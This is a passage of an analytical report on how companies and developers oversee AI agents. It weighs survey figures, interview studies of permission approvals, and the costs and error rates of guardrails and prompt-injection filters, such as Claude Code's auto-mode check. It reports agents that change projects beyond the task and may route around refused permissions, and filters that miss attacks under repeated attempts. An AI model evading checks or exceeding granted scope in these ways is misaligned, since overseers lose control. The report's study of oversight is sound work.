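Dynatrace describes the 69% figure in two ways within the same chapter. According to the headline, humans check about 69% of decisions. According to the text below it, humans validate agents' decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents", which would mean that about 69% of companies check at least some decisions. On that second reading, the figure would include a company that checked only one decision in a hundred, so it would not show that human checking is the rule.

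The headline version is hard to believe because, in the same survey, only 47% of respondents selected human review of outputs from a list of ways to validate agents' work. If those companies reviewed every decision and the others reviewed none, the average across companies would be 47%, not 69%. Either many respondents used human review but didn't select it, or they counted something else as human verification. Dynatrace's own description includes data quality checks, logs and traces, which software can produce without anyone looking at them.

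Even with clear wording, a manager would struggle to give a good estimate. If a person approves only the payment, which is one of the refund agent's four steps, the manager could say that people verify a quarter of the agent's decisions or all of its refunds. If staff read a weekly sample, some managers would count only the sample as checked, and others would count the whole week. Dynatrace gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, but that covers only chance in who was surveyed, not guesswork in their answers.

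Some managers don't know how many agents there are. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the data-governance vendor AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for the activity of unsanctioned agents. *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a survey by Harness, which sells software-delivery tools. In that survey, 77% of respondents were confident that they had a complete inventory of their agents, models and the servers that connect them to tools, but only 44% could verify it. Three quarters were confident that their agents were secure, yet 88% of this group had had a security incident in the past year, about the same as the 87% of all respondents.

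Dynatrace's percentage of verified decisions would be a poor measure of safety even if it were accurate, because it can rank a less safe policy above a safer one. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful refunds, the shop that has them check the 950 small refunds out of 1,000 verifies 95% of its agent's decisions and prevents 8% of the expected harm. If they checked only the 50 riskiest refunds, the shop would verify 5% of the decisions and prevent 72% of the harm.

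### What the sponsors sell

Dynatrace, which sells observability software, says in *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* that human verification is valuable and that observability makes it effective. It also calls manual review of the messages between agents a clear limit on growth. Both claims give readers a reason to buy observability software, whether they want to keep people involved or need fewer of them. Sponsors can get a useful result without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions, set the threshold for an acceptable answer, and pick which percentage goes in the headline.

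Deloitte, which advises companies on AI governance, surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries for its January 2026 report *State of AI in the Enterprise* and found that only 21% had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte describes mature governance as including clear boundaries between what an agent may decide alone and what needs approval, real-time monitoring that flags odd behaviour, and audit trails of the full chain of actions. The remaining companies, roughly 80%, don't necessarily let their agents run unchecked, since a company that made a person approve every action but had no real-time monitoring could easily be among them.

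Companies look better organised in surveys that offer different answers. The software vendor Creatio surveyed more than 600 leaders for *The State of Enterprise AI Adoption* and found that 29% had fully established AI governance, 44% had partly established it, 19% were developing it and 8% hadn't started. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards and certification company BSI, reports that 38% of companies have an AI governance programme. In a later Deloitte survey of 501 American leaders, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 39% considered their organisations prepared on risk, security and governance. The rise from Deloitte's earlier figure of 21% isn't evidence of progress, because Deloitte changed both the question and the population, and "prepared" is a lower bar than "mature". The later survey also excluded companies that weren't at least piloting agents.

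Sinch, which runs a platform that businesses use to send messages and make calls, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries about what happened after they launched AI agents, which should be easier to report than maturity. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% had rolled back or shut down an agent that dealt with customers. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

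These answers are good evidence that agents cause trouble after release, but "rolled back or shut down" could mean anything from restoring yesterday's version for an hour to abandoning a chatbot for good. Rolling back is also a form of human oversight, since somebody noticed a problem and intervened. The 74% could therefore be evidence for or against the companies' controls, depending on how much damage the agents did first.

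Among the companies with the most mature governance, the share was higher, at 81%. Sinch's chief product officer attributes this to better monitoring, which lets these companies see failures sooner. That may be right, but they may also just run more agents. If every agent had a one-in-five chance of being rolled back, independently of the others, the chance of at least one rollback would be 74% for a company with six agents and 83% for a company with eight. One or two more agents per company would then be enough to produce Sinch's gap, even if monitoring were the same.

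Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, also found that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicted successful deployment better than spending or governance maturity did. Because Sinch has a stake in this result, someone independent should repeat the comparison before developers use it to decide whether to keep an approval step.

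## Why developers decide that less oversight is enough

Executives can report what their companies let agents do alone, but they seldom know why a developer allowed one action and stopped another. Interviews with developers reveal more about the reasons, but most cover overseers of coding agents rather than builders. The overseers' reasons are therefore better documented, and some of them make less sense for a product like the refund agent.

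### What makes a developer approve a request

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to write a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the percentages on permissions are based on the other 107. The survey mostly offered reasons that interviewees had already given, so it shows how many people recognise a reason but was unlikely to turn up new ones. The researchers found respondents through professional contacts and social media, and just over half worked in Sweden or Brazil.

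| Request or circumstances | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only wants to read | More likely to approve | 98.1% |
| It runs in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to approve | 82.2% |
| The access has clear bounds | More likely to approve | 81.3% |
| The developer trusts the tool or its vendor | More likely to approve | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | More likely to approve | 55.1% |
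| The agent wants to delete files | Less likely to approve | 69.2% |
| The request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to approve | 67.3% |
| The agent wants sensitive data | Would never approve | 61.7% |
| It wants email or other personal information | Would never approve | 58.9% |
| It wants full control of the computer (root access) | Would never approve | 56.1% |

Most of these answers are rough estimates of p and L in the earlier inequality, p × d × L > r. A request unrelated to the task is more likely to be a mistake (higher p), and an isolated environment limits what a mistake can destroy (lower L). Respondents also check dangerous requests more carefully: 76.6% do so when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected.

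These answers compare one kind of request with another, however, so somebody who approves almost everything can truthfully report being less likely to approve a deletion. The answers are therefore compatible with the earlier finding in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which compared developers with each other and found that those building high-risk systems reported approving less carefully than others. A careless developer may still look harder at a deletion than at a request to read a file.

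Developers also approve actions faster when the requests are familiar or a deadline is close, though neither makes the action safer. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another described having three hours to deliver something and shipping the code after testing it but without reading any of it.

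A deadline increases the burden of a review, r, which can justify skipping one when little is at stake. Boredom mainly lowers the catch rate, d. A bored developer who calls the prompts pointless may be right that his answers catch little but still be wrong about the risk. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers not to treat a long run of approvals as proof that the user wants the same answer next time.

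Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) reported reading requests carefully. A third skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default, though respondents could choose more than one answer. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster", which is an objection to the delay rather than a claim that the actions are safe.

### Efficient rather than perfect oversight

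A developer who clicks through prompts may still check the agent at another time. Developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 did some of this work before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. Others settled on a design with the agent and broke the task into pieces small enough to test separately.

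The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the planning made monitoring less necessary, since small tasks finish quickly and developers can soon inspect the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues a year later, 50.5% of the 107 respondents set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupted or redirected an agent when necessary, 52.3% checked the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. At least ten respondents both stepped in and left agents largely alone, presumably on different tasks.

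Developers who reviewed the agent's code at the end found it slow to read because they hadn't written it, and they felt they had to read everything again each time the agent fixed something. So they took shortcuts by relying on passing tests, approving the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, or skimming the changes for anything odd.

Developers also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know, which is the hardest shortcut to defend. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Such a review takes at least as long as an expert's and probably catches much less. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

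Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Whether a shortcut is worth taking depends on the stakes. Suppose a full review costs $0.50 and catches 80% of harmful actions, while a quick look costs $0.05 and catches 40%. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and loses $5,000, the full review prevents $0.40 of expected loss per action, which is $0.10 less than it costs. The quick look prevents $0.20, for a net gain of $0.15. If the loss is $20,000, as with the tractor refund, the full review is the better choice, with a net gain of $1.10 compared with $0.75 for the quick look.

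Most of these developers worked at well-resourced technology firms, where the cost of computing hardly affected how they checked their agents. A small company might cut back on checks sooner to save money, or it might give its agents less to do.

### Checks that builders want but do without

In their accounts, developers complain about what oversight requires more often than they argue against it. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes the case closest to the farm-supply shop, a customer-support chatbot at a software company. Two engineers kept diaries of the project, and the researchers also interviewed eight AI experts from universities and industry.

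The first version of the chatbot looked up answers in the company's manuals, but its advice often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team rebuilt it around human-written procedures and used fixed rules to route many of the questions. Support staff got a web page where they could correct topics and log questions the chatbot had failed to resolve. A good deal of human judgement therefore went into the product before any customer saw an answer.

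Teams found it harder to keep checking the answers. Human evaluation took a lot of time, so they used it selectively, particularly when automatic scores conflicted with what they saw in use. Staffing, computing budgets and deadlines led them to postpone improvements they considered non-critical. Suksakul and colleagues present broad themes with few quotations, so it isn't clear how many of the postponed improvements were controls. They don't report anyone dismissing oversight as unnecessary.

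Some checks also produce results that a team can't use. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who build LLM products, held between February and May 2025. The practitioners' methods ranged from "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges by feel, to systematic evaluation. Some collected evaluation data but didn't know what to fix, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. Earlier research had found that teams struggled with tests that gave different results on each run and with the cost of labelling examples by hand. A test prevents no harm if nobody can correct the faults it finds, so a developer could reasonably stop running it, though testing each component separately might be better.

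A similar gap between wishes and practice appears in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Some only used LLMs, while others had deployed LLM-based tools. Nearly all brought up retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model bases its answer on documents it retrieves, but only one mentioned using it in practice. Many suggested training a model further on their own data, but none had done it. Almost all agreed that hosting models in-house would largely prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services.

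They lacked the data, money or expertise for some of these measures. One analyst called training a model themselves "disproportionate", which is close to "overkill", but was referring to a technical safeguard. Most of the 25 emphasised checking the model's output before it took effect, and described this human review as standing practice. Their missing safeguards are therefore not evidence that they had given up human oversight.

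For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers, who decide what a software team works on next, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said a lack of clarity about what responsible use of AI looks like was a challenge, 46.2% cited a lack of resources or tools, and 37.0% cited a lack of incentives. One interviewee explained that promotions depend on shipping products. Only 21.1% of survey respondents reported a lack of understanding of whether or why responsible use might be valuable, the answer closest to calling it overkill.

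These percentages need some caution, partly because the survey included people who only used generative AI at work. Also, 27.4% ticked "none" as their challenge, which adds up to more than 100% with the 76.6%, so at least a dozen people gave contradictory answers. Even so, a fifth of respondents had taken none of the listed actions, such as protecting private data or testing for bias. Confusion and a lack of resources explain this at least as well as a deliberate decision does.

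### Seven reasons for fewer checks

When developers do decide deliberately, their reasons fall into seven groups. Support for these reasons is uneven, especially among developers whose systems serve other people.

| Reason | Developers overseeing their own agents | People building or running systems for others |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes or internal use | Salerno and colleagues; Dhanorkar and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
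| Somebody can undo the action | Salerno and colleagues | Thurner and colleagues |
| The user checks anyway | Not applicable, as the developer is the user | Common practice, but no direct support as a reason to omit a control |
| Narrow scope | Salerno and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
| Tests or a sandbox do the job | Salerno and colleagues; Dhanorkar and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
| Trust from experience | Salerno and colleagues | No direct support; Thurner and colleagues report it as a danger |
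| Reliance on the model provider | Partial, in Salerno and colleagues | No direct support |

Each of the seven reasons is sound in some circumstances, but each fails in at least one real or hypothetical case.

### Low stakes and actions that somebody can undo

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues builds many prototypes and lets the agent "run wild" when the result only has to work in a demonstration. Another reads and approves every line, because colleagues rely on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when they make decisions about a larger system. Both are probably right, but the first would be wrong if the prototype became the product, because customers would then rely on code that nobody had reviewed.

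Internal use is a less reliable sign of low stakes. A security tester in the study by Thurner and colleagues found that a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gave access to the salaries of all employees. The assistant could do harm without changing or sending anything. Nearly all of Salerno's respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, but most of them would also never let an agent see sensitive data. Those two answers conflict when a harmless-looking search reaches the personnel files. The company needed to limit what the assistant could read, because requiring approval for each question would be clumsy.

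There is good reason for less oversight when an action is quick and easy to undo. An analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues would let an LLM lock a user's account during a suspected attack. If the suspicion is wrong, an administrator can unlock the account the next day, whereas waiting for approval might give an attacker more time. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of this work, including the handling of alerts about logins to the same account from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

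Other automatic responses are just as easy to switch off but do much more harm while they last. A manager in the same study pointed out that wrongly isolating a critical server or blocking a business partner's domain disrupts the business. Reconnecting the server takes a minute but doesn't recover the day of work already lost. The farm-supply shop can reverse a mistaken refund only if staff notice the mistake and the customer returns the money, so L should include the refunds the shop never recovers.

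*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The developers already use nearly the same criteria, so disagreement in practice is more likely to be about whether a particular action is reversible than about whether reversibility matters.

### Somebody else will check

In four of the 12 companies described in *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), agents did bounded jobs such as writing documentation or analysing faults. People, tests or other guardrails checked the output before it went any further. One company in a safety-regulated field required two people to evaluate code. When output is checked like this, approving each intermediate step would add little. The shop could let its agent draft replies without interruption if a support worker edits and sends every one.

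The arrangement fails if the support worker stops reading. A security manager told Thurner and colleagues that they feared this would happen gradually. The tool would work well, somebody would skip a review because it was easier, then skip another, and eventually the model would be making the decisions without anyone having agreed to that. A few of the 25 practitioners admitted that they didn't always verify the model's output.

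Relying on users to catch errors also fails when they can't recognise a mistake. Some of the security practitioners argued that only experts reliably spot errors in an LLM's output, although others considered LLMs most helpful to junior staff. A developer who relies on this safeguard has to consider whether the product's users will be experts or junior staff.

In larger organisations, each team may rely on another to check the product. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that so many teams were involved before a release that he trusted his colleagues had already approved the tool as responsible. If the compliance team in turn assumes that the product manager has checked the refund rules, the product can pass several reviews without anyone checking them.

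### Narrow scope, sandboxes and tests

A narrow task gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong, which is one reason most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used fixed workflows. One of Salerno's interviewees lets an agent write unit tests (small checks of single functions) with little monitoring, as long as it stays in the working directory. If the agent writes a useless test, the developer deletes it.

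But the limits the software enforces may be wider than the task the developer had in mind. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too without breaking any rule. Similarly, a $500 limit on refunds does not stop a shop's agent from paying $400 to the wrong customer.

A third interviewee refused several permission requests while an agent was fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents normally look for alternatives, and that doing so doesn't prove the agent bypassed anything. They propose letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach.

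Tests can replace human review of the code only if they capture what people want from the software. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees was willing to treat the code as a black box, provided that people took full responsibility for the test cases and the tests fully reflected the specification. This condition is hard to meet. If the agent misunderstands the shop's returns policy and also writes the tests, the code can pass them all and still refund boots that a customer has worn for a year.

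A published argument for not reading AI-written code, Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, describes a project that comes close to meeting the condition. Stannard maintains a parser, a program that breaks computer commands into their parts, and rarely reviews any of its code. At the time of writing, the coding agent Codex had been working on it without supervision for about two and a half days. He gives three reasons for trusting the result:

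- The parser has a narrow job. It identifies the parts of a command and leaves the question of whether the command is safe to other software. When a command is too complicated, it reports that it can't analyse it.
- Checking is cheap. The parser runs through thousands of example commands, with known correct answers, in under a minute, and each change has to pass all the old examples.
- Feedback comes quickly. Stannard also develops Netclaw, the AI assistant that uses the parser, so failures in real use soon become new examples.

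Stannard has removed human review from the parser, which helps Netclaw decide when to ask for human approval. Netclaw has thousands of active installations and uses the parser to check which commands match ones that a person has already approved. If the parser misreads a command, Netclaw may run something that its user never allowed.

Stannard's argument is convincing for ordinary commands, and he reports that new versions sometimes make things worse but that the process catches these regressions. The argument is weaker for attacks, because the original examples were commands that AI models had issued in Netclaw, and an attacker could look for a rare command that the parser misreads. Unnecessary prompts are also easier to notice than missing ones. They annoy users, who may complain, but a command that runs without a prompt attracts attention only if somebody is looking for it. Stannard looks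 for both kinds of error, but a team that relied on complaints would mostly hear about the unnecessary prompts.

Stannard doesn't extend the argument to software in general, and he recommends reading most AI-written code. He considers applications much harder to verify with reasonable effort when they handle user data, secrets and connections to other systems, as the refund agent does.

### Trust in the agent and in its provider

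In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. This is sensible for a task such as tidying code layout, where mistakes are easy to see and take a minute each to fix, so the developer can learn most of what matters from a short record of success.

When mistakes are rare and expensive, it takes a much longer record to justify dropping review. With the earlier figures for tractor refunds (a $0.50 review, an 80% catch rate and a $20,000 loss), dropping the review makes sense only if fewer than one refund in 32,000 is harmful. Suppose the manager has watched 200 refunds go through without a problem. An agent that made one harmful refund in 1,000 would still have an 82% chance of producing that record. A common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at three divided by the number of trials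 without a failure. By that rule, the shop would need 96,000 harmless refunds in a row, or about three months at 1,000 a day. Someone would have to check them all, and the count would start again if the shop changed the model.

The Singapore Consensus also favours relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, but it asks developers to base this on data about the agents' performance. A developer's growing ease with an agent isn't such data, particularly if he has been reading less and less of what it does.

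Of the reasons developers give for themselves, reliance on the model provider has the least evidence. In Salerno's survey, 57.0% were more willing to grant permissions when they trusted "the tool or vendor", but they may have been thinking of their own experience with the tool. All but one of the 25 security practitioners distrusted LLM providers, mainly because of what might happen to their data, yet most used commercial cloud services. This suggests that people can rely on a provider they distrust because they lack alternatives.

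Some problems are the provider's to deal with. One security engineer worried that a model might favour common threats over rare ones but felt unable to do anything about it, because the cause lay in training data that only the provider controlled. A shop with three developers is in the same position. But they can't leave the provider to handle anything that depends on their own business. One security team's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, since large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. Likewise, the provider of the shop's model has never seen the shop's returns policy and can't know that a customer requesting a $20,000 refund for a tractor still has the tractor.

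## What safety controls cost

The time and money that those teams lacked are only part of a control's burden. A control can take up reviewers' time, delay users, block legitimate requests, raise running costs, and require work to build and maintain. Surveys mostly ask about the cost of the whole agent, and only a few measurements isolate what a control adds.

### Reviewers' time

In the farm-supply shop example, the hypothetical $0.50 cost of reviewing a refund pays for one minute of work by an employee who costs $30 an hour. At 1,000 refunds a day, reviewing all of them would take nearly 17 hours of work a day, or about two full-time employees, while reviewing only the riskiest 50 would take 50 minutes. Expert review costs more, since five minutes of work by a doctor who costs $150 an hour comes to $12.50 per approval.

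Most teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of the time of the medical professionals and senior engineers it assists. Of 66 builders of deployed agents, 63.6% named fewer hours of human work as a benefit, but an approval step uses some of the time saved. The amount depends on how long checking the work takes compared with doing it. A nurse who takes 40 minutes to prepare an insurance file and five to check the agent's version still saves 35 minutes. A support worker who takes two minutes to decide on a refund and one to check the agent's decision saves only one minute.

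The person who has to check the work may also not be the one who saved time by using AI. Pydantic's *The Human-in-the-Loop is Tired*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for building and monitoring LLM software, describes a colleague who maintains an open-source framework. He wakes up to about thirty pull requests (proposed code changes), each produced overnight by somebody's AI. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take five hours, so he makes snap judgements and has been tempted to have an AI do the reviewing too. The post's author also describes spending close to two full days on a plan for an LLM that then made a senseless mistake, so checking in advance takes time too. This is one company's experience, without measured timings, but it fits the shortage of review capacity that Madrona found.

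### Delay

In LangChain's survey, 20% of respondents named latency, the time a user waits for a response, as a barrier to putting agents into production. Only quality ranked higher, at 32%. At companies with 2,000 or more employees, security came second at 24.9%, ahead of latency.

Builders of deployed agents seem less troubled by delay. Pan and colleagues asked them about latency, and of the 27 who answered, four (14.8%) called it a critical problem that blocked deployment and 16 (59.3%) called it marginal. Even if these 27 were a random sample, the true share of blocked systems could be anywhere from about 5% to a third. Of the 53 who answered a separate question, 66% accepted response times of minutes or longer. That figure appears to include the 17% who had not yet set a limit, which would leave about half who had definitely accepted such a wait.

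Neither survey separates the agent's working time from the time a guardrail or an approval step adds. The answers are more useful as a guide to how much delay a team can add. Users who already accept a five-minute wait won't notice a two-second check.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) measured how long guardrail checks take. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and they included its products in the comparison. The average time per check ranged from about 0.04 seconds for a small classifier to almost nine seconds for an LLM that reasoned step by step before deciding. The LLMs included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the slowest times are probably out of date.

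A check of 0.04 seconds fits easily into a telephone conversation, but after nine seconds of silence a caller may think the line is dead. The same delay hardly matters at night, when no customer is waiting. If the shop's agent processes 3,000 refunds after closing time, the nine-second checks take seven and a half hours one after another, or 45 minutes if ten run at once. Only five of the 20 systems covered in interviews by Pan and colleagues had to respond in real time, and teams building voice and specialised chat agents were still working to match the speed of human conversation. Other teams collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight.

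When a person has to approve an action, most of the delay usually comes from waiting for that person. A refund request that arrives at six on Friday evening may take a manager only one minute to review, but if the manager returns at nine on Monday, the customer has waited 63 hours. That delay may still be acceptable if the alternative is slower. Some teams pointed out that an agent taking five minutes was over ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague, especially when they were short of staff.

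### False blocks

A filter set to catch more harmful requests will usually block more legitimate ones too, because some legitimate requests look suspicious. For example, a customer with no harmful intent might write "ignore my last message, I want to return both tractors."

Commercial filters differ widely in this trade-off. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored a perfect 1.000 on three of five collections of harmless prompts, but 0.010 on a collection of attacks called SAGE. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.922 on SAGE, but only 0.112 on one of the harmless collections. These are F1 scores, not false-block rates. They combine the share of items of a given kind that a filter recognises with how often it is right when it applies that label. If every prompt in a collection is harmless, an F1 score of F means that the filter let through a share of F /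 (2 − F). On that assumption, Bedrock let through about 6% of the harmless collection on which it scored 0.112. By the same formula, Azure caught about 0.5% of the SAGE attacks. Enkrypt AI's own product did well on both kinds of test, so someone outside the company should repeat them.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates directly. The researchers, from the IT consultancy Capgemini and French universities, used gpt-5.4-mini as a judge that reads each input and decides whether to block it. Their method repeatedly rewrites the judge's instructions to let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping missed attacks below a limit of 10%, 20% or 30%. They tested it on BIPIA, where attackers hide instructions in outside material that the model reads, and on Deepset, a smaller collection of attacks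 typed directly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the same trade-off in actual use. Its "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. A fast filter allows or flags each action, and a slower step then reasons about the flagged ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often the check wrongly blocked an action, out of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and how often it missed one it should have caught, out of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

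| Check | Tested on | Harmful items missed | Legitimate items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jawad and colleagues, 10% limit | BIPIA | 1% | 22% |
| Jawad and colleagues, 20% limit | BIPIA | 14% | 15% |
| Jawad and colleagues, 30% limit | BIPIA | 18% | 11% |
| Jawad and colleagues, 10% limit | Deepset | 4% | 6% |
| Jawad and colleagues, 30% limit | Deepset | 9% | 0% |
| Anthropic, fast filter alone | Coding actions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
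| Anthropic, both steps | Coding actions | 17% | 0.4% |

Stricter detection limits block more legitimate content, and how much more depends heavily on the kind of attack. Moving from the loosest limit to the strictest doubled the false-block rate on BIPIA from 11% to 22%, but added only six points on Deepset. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. Its 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

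Strict instructions help more against an attacker who can keep trying. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, with the older gpt-4o-mini as judge. The judge missed at most 7% of attacks with their strictest instructions, but 80% after only 40 attempts with instructions from an ordinary optimiser. In the main test, however, the judge blocked 42% of legitimate inputs with the strictest instructions, compared with 12% with the optimiser's.

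Some filters are bad in any setting. On BIPIA, a classifier from ProtectAI missed 88% of attacks and blocked 12% of legitimate inputs, while another classifier, PIGuard, missed 15% and blocked 14%. A developer who had tried only the ProtectAI classifier on such attacks could reasonably call it overkill, but would be wrong to conclude the same about filters in general.

Even a filter with a low false-block rate can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 50 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others stops 45 harmful requests and about 2,000 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

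The filter may still be worth having. If each harmful request would cost the shop $500, the filter prevents a loss of $22,500 a day and pays for itself as long as each false block costs less than about $11. If an attacker can get at most a $10 voucher, the filter prevents a loss of $450 a day and pays for itself only if each false block costs no more than 23 cents. The shop could also send everything the filter stops to its support staff. At $0.50 each, those reviews would cost about $1,020 a day, compared with $50,000 for reviewing every request, and honest customers stopped by the filter would wait for a review instead of being refused.

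False blocks add up when an application uses several filters in a row. If five independent filters each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, together they block 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), or about 9,600 out of 100,000 legitimate requests a day. To keep the total at 2%, each filter could wrongly block only about 0.4%. Real filters are seldom independent. If all five wrongly block the same requests, the total stays near 2%, but they probably also miss the same attacks, so the last four add little protection.

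The harm from a false block also depends on who is blocked. In Claude Code, the blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so Anthropic estimates that a false block leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over from the check. When the shop refuses a customer a valid refund, she has no such easy alternative and may buy her next pair of boots elsewhere.

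The number of blocked actions does not show how many blocks were justified. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could account for Gusto's figure.

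### Running expense

Respondents to LangChain's survey cited cost less often than in previous years, which LangChain attributes to falling model prices and better efficiency. Pan and colleagues found exceptions in systems that handled so many requests that paying a provider for each one became too expensive. The team behind one such system ran its own model on computers the company already had.

Cleanlab's results at first seem to contradict this, since cost was the top concern for smaller deployments, while latency and reliability were the main concerns for busy ones. Fixed expenses may explain the difference. A monitoring subscription of $2,000 a month adds $2 to each request if there are 1,000 requests a month, and a fifth of a cent if there are a million. A busy product also has more users to notice slow responses. But Cleanlab asked about agents as a whole, so its ranking doesn't show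 whether small teams find the controls or the agents themselves expensive.

The cost of an automatic check depends mostly on how much reasoning the model does. Anthropic's two-step check reduces this cost by reasoning only about actions flagged in a quick first step, and the second step reuses nearly all the text that the first has already processed. If a quick check costs a tenth of a cent and a reasoned one costs a cent, reasoning about 100,000 actions would cost $1,000. Checking all of them quickly and reasoning only about the 8.5% that are flagged would cost $185. Having people review all 100,000 at $0.50 each would cost $50,000, so a developer who rejects an automatic check because of its price probably has a very small budget or a very large number of requests.

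In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging users on several of its plans for the extra text that the check processes, so the cost of running it is no longer a reason for those users to turn it off.

### Building and maintaining the control

A team needs examples to test a check on before it can trust the check, and collecting them can take longer than writing the check. One team told Pan and colleagues that it had spent months creating about 40 test scenarios for its agent and another six months reaching roughly 100. A team building voice agents couldn't cover all its clients with one standard set of tests, because each client had its own products, tools and dialect. Three teams were still struggling to fit their agents into the automatic tests that run before a software release, because an agent doesn't give the same answer every time.

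Measuring rare failures takes especially large test sets, just as the shop would need a very long record of harmless refunds before dropping review. By the same rule of thumb, a filter that catches all of 100 labelled attacks may still miss up to 3% of such attacks, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300. The method used by Jawad and colleagues needs even more because it compares many versions of the instructions, and one of them may do well by luck. Its guarantee no longer holds if the users, the mix of attacks or the judge model change.

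In Cleanlab's survey, 70% of regulated enterprises rebuilt the software around their agents every three months or faster, compared with 41% of unregulated ones. One respondent had moved from LangChain to Microsoft's Azure in two months and was considering moving back. The labelled examples may survive a rebuild, but somebody has to reconnect the approval steps and test the filters again. If Cleanlab's small sample is representative, the companies with the strictest rules repeat this work most often.

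Restrictions on what an agent may do also need upkeep. A sandbox, as Anthropic notes of its own, needs new settings for each new capability, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, calls managing the permissions a tedious cycle. Anthropic tells this story to promote auto mode as the alternative, but the complaint is credible because a list of allowed commands goes out of date whenever employees find a new use for the agent.

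### More output with fewer prompts

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Since auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check, this is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much the time spent on prompts reduces output.

The figure may well be too high. When Anthropic published it on 7 August 2026, people had to turn on auto mode themselves, and those who did may already have been more productive or had more tasks that an agent could finish alone. If they would have shipped 15% more pull requests anyway, auto mode would account for an increase of only about 9% (1.25 / 1.15 = 1.087). Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared different people or the same people before and after the switch. A week later, it made auto mode the default on some plans and left it optional on others. Comparing users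 on these two sets of plans over time would be more convincing, because a default also reaches people who would never have looked for the setting.

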